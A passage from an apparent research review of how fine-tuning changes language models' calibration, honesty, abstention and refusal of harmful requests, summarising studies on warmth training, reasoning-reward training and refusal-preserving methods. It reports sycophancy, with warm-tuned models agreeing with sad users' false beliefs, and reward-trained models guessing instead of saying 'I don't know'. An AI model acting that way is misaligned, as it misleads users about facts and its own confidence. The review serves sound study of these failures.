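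Even these figures need careful reading, because a model that hasn't learned a task may produce text that isn't an attempt at it, and its confidence in such text means little. The researchers therefore also compared the first epoch with the last. PRR fell in 110 of 216 cases, but only two of the declines were significant. Most of the large changes probably happen as the model first learns the task. Later training can still matter, since PRR sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

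### Confidence rises for answers that resemble the training data

Fine-tuning tended to raise the average token probability of most outputs, whether or not they improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of test answers rose in confidence but fell in quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while 12% did the reverse.

Suppose a model gives a right answer 70% confidence and a wrong answer to another question 60%. After another epoch of fine-tuning, it gives the same two answers, but its confidence in the wrong one has risen to 80% because the wording resembles the training answers. The wrong answer now has the higher confidence. Reversals like this were common for BART and Flan-T5. In some tests, they made up almost all the cases in which the order of two confidence scores flipped but the order of the answers' quality didn't.

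To test whether similarity to the training data explained the change in confidence, the researchers measured each test example's highest cosine similarity to any training example. Confidence rose with similarity on SQuAD and GSM8K, and the relationship was statistically significant but small. Similarity therefore explains only part of the change. It could lead the support-transcript assistant to assign a higher probability to a wrong answer about the botanist if the answer had the tone and structure of a typical support reply.

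*Confident in a Confidence Score* also concludes that measures based on agreement among answers tend to be underconfident. That conclusion needs checking because it relies on the variance among dropout answers, one of the seven measures with a doubtful sign.

For the downstream test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on some of the TruthfulQA questions that have a definite answer, then used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right from wrong answers on the rest. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases, and about half the cases are still worse if the doubtful measures are reversed. For example, one model's answer before fine-tuning was correctly that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, its answer was that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

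AUROC rose for four models and fell for two when confidence was measured by average token probability. The larger drop was for Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.687 to 0.553 (0.5 is chance). Only BART and Flan-T5 exceeded 0.56 after fine-tuning. A developer who used these scores to decide which answers to send for human review would have gained very little.

### General instruction tuning is a different case

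Instruction tuning turns a base model into a general assistant, usually through SFT on many kinds of request followed by reinforcement learning or preference training. When a firm fine-tunes an assistant on support transcripts, instruction tuning has already changed the model's calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured that earlier change. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markup that labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The averages over the six models are:

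| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 points and the Brier score by 6.5 points. Overall, ECE more than tripled, but the increase varied widely between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

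The chat template added about 0.027 to ECE, less than the tuning itself did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template makes a model treat an answer as its own, so they showed each tuned model the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked how confident it was. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining.

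Concern about post-training goes back at least to 2022. In 2023, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had harmed the model's calibration. Tian and colleagues found the same for the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. They attribute this to RLHF encouraging a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right.

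Asking GPT-4 or ChatGPT to state its confidence often gave better-calibrated estimates than measuring agreement among its sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.445 with sample agreement, 0.350 when it was asked for a percentage, and 0.198 when it was asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found far worse calibration for stated percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models with the chat template. But they asked for a percentage on every option, including the three wrong ones. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that rated every option at 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. Their test therefore measures whether a model rejects wrong answers it is shown, while Tian and colleagues tested confidence in the answer the model chose.

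Even when studies all use token probabilities, whether instruction tuning appears to harm calibration can depend on how they measure it. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared open models before and after tuning, using two error measures and three ways of reading confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions of MMLU. In those cases, static calibration error (SCE), which also counts the confidence given to options the model didn't choose, worsened or barely changed.

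The results also depended on how confidence was measured. When Oh and Hwang used the lowest score within the text of each option, SCE fell by 1 to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two tasks. When they used the answer letters, SCE rose for every model and task. They consider SCE with answer letters the strictest test and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under it. That seems right for tasks that use all the probabilities, but a user who sees only the chosen answer has more reason to care about ECE.

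None of these comparisons isolates the effect of SFT, because the tuned models had usually also had preference training or reinforcement learning. The comparisons are better evidence about the assistants that firms start from than about the effects of a firm's own fine-tuning.

### Why the same loss can help or harm

SFT uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* when the model gives the training answer probability *p*. Suppose the model already gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60%. It prefers that answer, so further training can't improve its accuracy on the question. The loss nevertheless keeps falling as confidence rises:

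| Probability of the right answer | Loss | Upward push on the answer's raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each fine-tuning step pushes the model toward the training answer with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. The push shrinks as *p* rises but never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the model's confidence. If the model also becomes more confident on similar questions that it gets wrong, it becomes overconfident.

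On questions that the model hasn't mastered, the same loss discourages overconfidence. Suppose it gets six of ten yes-or-no questions right and gives each of its answers confidence *c*. The average loss is

$$-0.6\ln c - 0.4\ln(1-c)$$

The loss is lowest at *c* = 0.6, where confidence equals accuracy. It is 0.67 there, compared with 0.98 at *c* = 0.9. Training on such questions should therefore improve calibration as long as the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Once it has memorized all ten answers, certainty again gives the lowest loss.

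In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found results that fit this account. They used SLiCK to divide the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, into those known and those unknown to Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of each. Calibration was best with only unknown questions and generally got worse as the share of known ones rose, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets.

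When a model was trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept climbing, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together in training on unknown questions. On questions outside the training task, the model trained on known questions had average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

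This conflicts with a remedy for hallucination from Gekhman and colleagues, who suggested filtering out unfamiliar facts because learning them makes a model less truthful. The familiar facts that remain are the ones that made Wang and colleagues' models overconfident. A developer who filters this way could see no loss of accuracy and still end up with a model whose confidence is less informative. Filtering out familiar facts instead doesn't reliably help either. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved ECE on one science dataset (ARC-Challenge) but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

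### When fine-tuning makes calibration much better

The strongest opposing case comes from Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They fine-tuned two sizes of Ministral 3, an open model family, to predict whether a reader of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. They tested the models on readers who were not in the training data.

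| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reader's past likes | 59.0% | 0.0642 | 0.248 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.2004 | 0.294 | 75% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 8B after SFT | 75.8% | 0.0056 | 0.162 | 78% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, the model did worse than a simple count of each reader's past likes. Afterwards, its calibration was almost perfect, and it distinguished better between right and wrong predictions. The 3B version improved nearly as much, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.165 to 0.009.

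The training conditions were close to ideal for getting calibrated predictions from cross-entropy. Training used each of the 57,185 cases only once, so the model had little chance to memorize them. The outcomes are also noisy, since two readers with similar histories may react differently to the same comment, so predictions made with certainty would often have incurred a large loss. Overconfidence is more likely with support transcripts, because they usually pair each question with one definite answer and developers often train on them for several epochs.

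Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue more generally that SFT produces calibrated models because cross-entropy rewards matching the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning and DPO instead concentrate probability on whatever scores well. They trained Qwen3 4B with each method on the same data from seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
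| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The improvement under SFT is large and useful in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up a trivia question only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the SFT model, the system achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while looking up 58% of the questions. With the original model, the threshold gave little control over how often the system looked questions up, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to about 31%.

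But the training differed from ordinary task fine-tuning in two ways. The data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and the researchers used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence for three of the seven tasks, so SFT had trained the model directly on the judgement they tested. For the maths and trivia tasks, they also trained the model only on correct answers it had generated itself. When they used GSM8K's own solutions instead, accuracy on that task fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

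ECE fell under both reinforcement learning and DPO, so the results also don't show that either method made calibration worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the drops to higher accuracy, but under DPO accuracy rose by only 3.1 points while ECE fell by 4.6. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that SFT did much better than the other two methods on the tasks in the training data.

### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

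Neither study answers that question. Schwager and colleagues tested new readers on the same task and left other kinds of data to future work. Xie and colleagues tested the seven tasks they had trained on, and warn that confidence may be unreliable for questions unlike the training data.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then asked it to answer TruthfulQA questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Standard SFT raised accuracy on questions about the invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 13.9 points and the Brier score worsened by 0.147. In the earlier example of ten answers, moving from 60% to 90% confidence raised the Brier score by only 0.09.

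Prashant and colleagues designed a learning-rate schedule called FINCH to limit such damage. They reason that an update can harm old abilities only as far as it moves the weights. Its size depends on the learning rate and the gradient, and the gradient can't be large unless the model's predictions are far from the training answers. With learning rate η and current training loss *L*, this gives an upper limit for a single step:

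$$\text{increase in loss on old tasks} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

*C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants that depend on the network. FINCH holds the first term steady by setting

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L + \varepsilon}},\; \eta_{\text{max}}\right)$$

where the average loss *L̄* covers recent batches and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. At a loss of 4 the learning rate is half its base value. At a loss of 0.25 it is double, unless it reaches the cap. The model therefore takes small steps while the material is new to it and larger ones as it learns. FINCH needs no old data and doesn't change the loss itself.

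The limit describes the worst case, and Prashant and colleagues don't claim it is tight. It also doesn't account for which facts the new ones resemble. In the interference experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, places with random identifiers did far less harm than places with plausible names, but FINCH would slow down for both if the loss were equally high.

The schedule worked well on most measures. The table shows changes from the original model. A higher Brier score is worse, and the last column averages four tests of general ability.

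| Method | Accuracy on the authors | TruthfulQA | Brier score on TruthfulQA | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 | −9.6 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5% | −12.0 | +13.6 | −5.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 | −7.4 |
| STM (ignores hard tokens) | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 | +0.1 |

LoRA and the L2 penalty reduced the loss of general ability but did almost nothing to preserve the Brier score. STM preserved the score, but only because the model learned hardly anything about the authors.

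FINCH kept general ability intact, but the Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points. Its advantage over standard SFT may come from preserved accuracy rather than better calibration, because the Brier score also rises when a model gets more answers wrong. If a model always states 90% confidence, changing one answer from right to wrong raises that answer's squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. At that confidence, lost accuracy would account for about 11 of the 14.7 points under standard SFT but only 2 of the 9.1 under FINCH. Changes in confidence would then account for about 7 points under FINCH and less than 4 under standard SFT. This is a rough estimate, since Prashant and colleagues don't report the distribution of stated confidence, but it suggests that FINCH preserved knowledge much better than it preserved confidence.

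### Training methods that aim at calibration

Some methods change the loss so that it stops rewarding ever higher confidence. The simplest is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the alternatives. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target for the right answer is 92.5% instead of 100%. If the model's confidence exceeds that target, the loss pushes it back down.

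Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration is significantly worse after instruction tuning and argue that label smoothing can prevent this. Smoothing helps very little in some settings, which they connect to the size of a model's vocabulary and internal vectors. It also has a simpler limit, since a target of 92.5% is still far too high for a model that is right 60% of the time.

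Wang and colleagues apply such a penalty only to material the model already knows. Their method, CogCalib, works as follows:

1. Train briefly so that the model picks up the format of the task.
2. On a separate set of questions, find the loss that best divides those the model gets right from those it gets wrong.
3. During training, treat an example as known if its loss is below that threshold.
4. Add label smoothing or a similar penalty for known examples, and use ordinary cross-entropy for the others.
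5. Update the threshold regularly, because the model keeps learning.

The threshold matched their sampling-based labels for about 99% of multiple-choice examples and 84% of open-ended ones. For Llama 3 8B, CogCalib lowered ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard SFT over seven tasks, with similar accuracy. On the multiple-choice tasks, it also beat temperature scaling by 56%. Wang and colleagues report that the gains carried over to questions outside the training task, which makes CogCalib more promising than FINCH for this purpose. But they compare it with other ways of fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the model was better calibrated than before fine-tuning.

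*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence in preference-trained models to "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on preferred answers. It proposes further fine-tuning on domain-specific knowledge, which can, up to a point, restore calibration without lowering performance. Beyond that point, further performance gains trade off against calibration, so the method adds a penalty on ECE to keep the error low.

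*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) pursues the same aim with bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another. It measures accuracy and calibration error in four open models that were notably poorly calibrated after preference training. Accuracy shows whether the models gave fewer right answers as calibration improved, but a ranking measure such as AUROC is needed to show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

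## Can honesty decline in a model that still refuses harmful requests?

Truthfulness, at least, can decline while a model keeps refusing harmful requests. In the best-documented case, researchers trained five models to sound warmer, and the models then made more factual errors but refused harmful requests about as often as before. The evidence on abstention is less complete because the studies that found the largest drops in abstention did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

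### What would count as proof

To show that honesty and refusal can change independently, researchers have to measure both in the same model, before and after the same training. Most of the experiments described so far measured only one. For example, Kaplan and colleagues measured forgotten facts but not refusals.

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the data are harmless, as *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, so researchers have to check in each experiment whether refusals survived. Chance also affects the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models in the same way to see how much their harmfulness scores would vary.

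The refusal test must also be large enough to detect a loss. Suppose a model refuses 48 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 47 afterwards. The measured rate fell by only 2 points, but with so few requests, a true fall of 10 points would still fit this result. With 500 requests and the same rates, the largest fall that would fit is just under 5 points.

Researchers need a control, such as a model trained on similar data without the suspected cause, to explain why honesty declined, but not to show that it did.

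### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured both honesty and refusal of harmful requests. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, using LoRA for the four open models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. They tested the versions saved after two epochs, when most of the gain in warmth had occurred.

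Error rates rose on all four sets of questions:

| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as a user would ask them | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation questions from MASK | Conspiracy theories | 5.2 points |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 4.9 points |

For example, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral-Small replied that many believe he escaped and that declassified US documents support the idea.

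For harmful requests, Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, a widely used collection of them. GPT-4o judged whether each response began to comply or showed willingness to, and it agreed with each of two human raters 92% of the time. The published results for each model can be set side by side:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Right on plain questions | Right when a sad user suggests a wrong answer |
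|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 99.0% → 98.7% | 82.7% → 73.0% | 76.8% → 49.3% |
| Llama 70B | 95.4% → 93.5% | 78.5% → 73.7% | 71.9% → 61.7% |
| Llama 8B | 97.9% → 98.3% | 70.7% → 70.5% | 66.4% → 51.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5% → 52.1% | 83.0% → 67.9% | 74.5% → 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% → 98.5% | 91.9% → 87.8% | 89.2% → 82.3% |

On average, accuracy on plain questions fell by 6.8 points, while refusals fell by 0.3 points. This meets the standard of proof, and Qwen 32B is the clearest case. A developer who ran only AdvBench would have seen no change, even though the model now gave the wrong answer about half the time when a user expressed sadness and a false belief.

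The results for the other models are less clear. Llama 8B lost almost nothing on plain questions, so its decline appears only when the user adds personal context or a mistaken belief. Mistral-Small's refusal rate stayed steady, but it was already poor. Llama 70B's refusals could have fallen by up to about 5 points within the published margins of error. The "10 to 30 percentage points" in the paper's abstract overstates the effect on plain questions, where only Mistral-Small lost more than 10.

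General ability tests would not have revealed the decline either. Scores on MMLU and on school maths problems barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect on errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### Were the warm models less honest, or only less accurate?

Most of the results concern truthfulness, but the questions in which the user suggests an answer come closer to testing honesty in the technical sense. If a model answers a plain question correctly and then agrees with a user who suggests a wrong answer, it probably still has the right answer and isn't giving it. This is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what users believe whether or not it is true.

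Warmth training raised errors by 7.6 points when the user suggested no answer and by 11.0 points when the user suggested a wrong one. The 3.4-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much more the warm models deferred to users. The other 7.6 points could be because the models lost knowledge or because they became less likely to report knowledge they still had. Ibrahim and colleagues did not probe the models' internal activations, which might have helped distinguish these two explanations.

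The results provide little evidence about abstention. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI" to find responses in which a model declined to answer. They left these responses out of the error rates, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted declining as correct. On the medical questions, the number of such responses fell from 708 to 56 for Llama 8B and from 633 to 50 for Llama 70B, out of 14,000 per model. For Mistral-Small, it rose on every test. A phrase search can't show whether the Llama models stopped admitting ignorance or only dropped a routine disclaimer about medical advice.

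### Why the refusals may have survived

Ibrahim and colleagues probably helped keep the refusal rate steady by sorting the original conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampling equally from each. They did this partly because leaving refusals out might have trained the models to comply with harmful requests.

The training set therefore worked a little like replay, with roughly 270 of its conversations protecting refusals. This is an upper estimate because the filter for this type matched any answer containing phrases such as "I apologize" or "Unfortunately", and many of those answers must have had nothing to do with harm. Most of the conversations were ordinary, and their answers changed only in tone, so nothing comparable protected the models' willingness to contradict a user.

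Ibrahim and colleagues report one AdvBench score per model, without a breakdown by the user's mood. When users expressed sadness, the gap in errors between warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. The published scores don't rule out a similar effect on refusals, in which a warm model refuses a plain harmful request but complies when the user sounds desperate.

### The "cold" control

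To test whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o make the rewritten answers concise and neutral instead of warm, then fine-tuned two of the models on these "cold" answers. Accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4% for Llama 70B and fell from 82.6% to 81.4% for Qwen 32B. Across all conditions, cold training changed error rates by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease.

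The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), added a cold version of GPT-4o, which also stayed close to the original. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o because cold training was unstable at the warm version's learning rate and needed a lower one. The journal version also reports the rise in errors on disinformation as 5.4 points instead of 5.2.

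The control is good evidence that this training process did not by itself make models less accurate. But Ibrahim and colleagues published no AdvBench scores for the cold models, so it isn't known whether those models also kept refusing harmful requests.

### Neutral training can do the same

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the root cause of these declines. They rebuilt the training set from the same source with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before. One version used the original ChatGPT answers with no change of tone. If warmth were responsible, training on this version should have done little harm.

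It did at least as much harm as the warm version on many tests. The table gives results before and after training on the unaltered answers. The MASK column is the honesty score, and the last column is the share of responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, that GPT-4o judged to be safe:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MASK | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 65% | 50% → 34% | 81% → 84% |
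| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% → 70% | 68% → 42% | 90% → 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% → 73% | 31% → 63% | 93% → 87% |

Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 became less honest on MASK without becoming less safe. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used only 125 MASK examples, so each change has a margin of error of about 12 points, but both declines in honesty are larger than that. The changes in the two models' safe responses are small enough to be chance.

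Fine-tuning evidently doesn't always preserve safety at the expense of honesty. On MASK, Qwen3 8B's honesty score doubled while its safe responses fell by 6 points, but its TruthfulQA score fell as much as Llama's. Qwen may have become more evasive under pressure, which MASK doesn't penalize.

BeaverTails is also an imperfect test of refusals, because a response can be safe without being a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measures both compliance and harmfulness in models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Compliance was generally more common than harmful output, and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance rose overall during training while harmfulness fell. Llama 3.1 8B could therefore have kept its safety score while refusing less often. Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence on refusals, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues provide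 better evidence on honesty.

The two control experiments differed in several ways that may explain why their results seem to conflict. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers, while the neutral ones were ChatGPT's original text. The neutral training set was much larger, and the models trained on it were mostly smaller. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA as a choice between two options, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in free text. Both explanations may be partly right, and Shi, Mehreen and colleagues accept that the choice of tone matters.

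Either way, honesty declined in some of the models without a matching loss of safety. If the cause is a mismatch between the training data and the test questions, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue, the problem extends well beyond companionship apps. A firm that fine-tunes an assistant on its support transcripts could get the same result even if it wasn't trying to make the assistant sound warm.

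Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also tried a smaller training set of 4,803 examples matched to the tests. It included safety questions and used a different tone for each subject. This raised Llama's safe responses by 8 points and lowered its TruthfulQA score by only 3, but its MASK score still fell by 8. The MASK drop is within the margin of error, so it only weakly suggests that examples chosen for safety may not protect honesty.

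Neither group measured calibration, which may well have worsened in the warm models unless their confidence fell along with their accuracy.

### Reasoning training and the loss of "I don't know"

Abstention can fall much further than truthfulness did in the warmth experiments. The best-known example comes from reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but all four abstained less often on unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards.

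This happens because a right answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, as it did in one of the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only abstaining earns 1. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. In a manual check, about 87% of its problems really were unanswerable. Suppose the model gives a problem probability *q* of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *p* if it were answerable. Abstaining then earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, so abstaining pays when

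$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If the model would solve half of such problems, it should abstain when its estimate of *q*, the chance that the problem has no answer, is above one in three. Without unanswerable problems in the training data, *q* is effectively zero and abstaining is never the better choice.

The remedy worked very well for the three larger models. Each cell shows the result of standard training, then the result with 10% unanswerable problems:

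| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable SelfAware questions | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model's abstention did not rise much until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture. In the other models, larger shares could lower accuracy on answerable maths. When half of the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

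Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. The maths results give this some support, since the models still solved most of the school problems. The SelfAware results don't, because the test used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A model that abstains on 99% of those might also abstain on most answerable ones, as the HotpotQA model did after rehearsal.

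None of the study's eight benchmarks contains harmful requests, and its "refusal rate" measures only abstention. The study therefore shows a severe loss of abstention, but not whether the models still refuse harmful requests.

### Later attempts to restore abstention

The reward that Shi, Zhao and Song used gives a model at least as much for abstaining on an answerable problem as for answering it wrongly. *Abstain-R1* instead deducts 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. A model that would solve half of the answerable problems therefore gets a higher expected reward from abstaining only when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 60%, or 83% if its explanation is wrong. The penalty should discourage indiscriminate abstention and would be worth copying in other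 training schemes.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from about 4,600 worked examples, then practised on a mixture of questions, roughly 30% of them unanswerable. The paper reports that the model became competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, at handling unanswerable questions. It also reports how often the model wrongly responds "I don't know" to answerable questions. However, the paper's three test sets, like those of Shi, Zhao and Song, don't cover harmful requests.

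Many of those worked examples came from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025. It covers several reasons for abstaining, including missing context, false premises, outdated information and questions to which nobody knows the answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned counterparts, using AbstentionBench and maths problems that each lacked one necessary fact. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were generally better at abstaining, although that result was due to only four of the six pairs.

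Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. That fits the results of Shi, Zhao and Song, but sibling models can differ in other ways too. In one pair, DeepSeek trained the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B and Meta trained the instruction-tuned version. Testing one model before and after reasoning training would provide stronger evidence.

They found that on unanswerable questions, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter. The models then continued anyway, sometimes assuming a plausible value for a missing number. This resembles a failure of self-expression more than one of self-knowledge, since the model had already written down the reason to abstain. But a model can mention a gap without concluding that the question has no answer.

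They designed a reward to make models stop sooner:

$$\text{reward} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and abstains after 20 sentences, it scores 0.625. If it abstains after 8, it scores about 0.81.

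Training four models with this reward raised correct abstention by about 15 to 18 points on average (the abstract and the results section give different figures), lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points and shortened the reasoning by 44%. But a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable for both rewards, so much of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, as it did for Shi, Zhao and Song. The training and test questions also came from the same two benchmarks. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that abstaining for safety reasons may need a different kind of reward, such as one that checks how a model reasons about norms.

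## What do refusal-preserving methods hold fixed, and what do they test?

Most refusal-preserving methods hold fixed how a model responds to a few hundred safety prompts, or the weights and activations that seem to produce those responses. Their tests mostly measure the same kind of safety behavior. Five recent studies together compare more than a dozen such methods. Two measure truthfulness, but neither gives a separate truthfulness score for the model before fine-tuning. None of the five measures abstention or calibration.

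### Training on refusals or matching an earlier copy

The clearest comparison comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples, from the public WildJailbreak collection, to each task's 5,000 examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were benign requests, worded to look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. They kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly.

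Their loss has three terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(X),\,Y\bigr) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(X_r),\,Y_r\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(f_\theta(X_r),\,Z_r\bigr)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the first term is ordinary SFT on the task examples *X* and their answers *Y*. The second term, supervised replay, trains the model to give the stored answers *Y*<sub>r</sub> to the safety prompts *X*<sub>r</sub>. The third term, distillation, penalizes the mean squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible next token and the scores *Z*<sub>r</sub> that the original model gave on the same safety examples. Setting α to 0 or 1 turns distillation off or on, and β does the same for replay.

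Suppose the original model opens its answer to some harmful request with a refusal 70% of the time. Replay trains the model to raise that figure towards 100%, so it can make the model refuse more often than it originally did. Distillation penalizes any move away from 70%, up or down, so at best it preserves the original rate.

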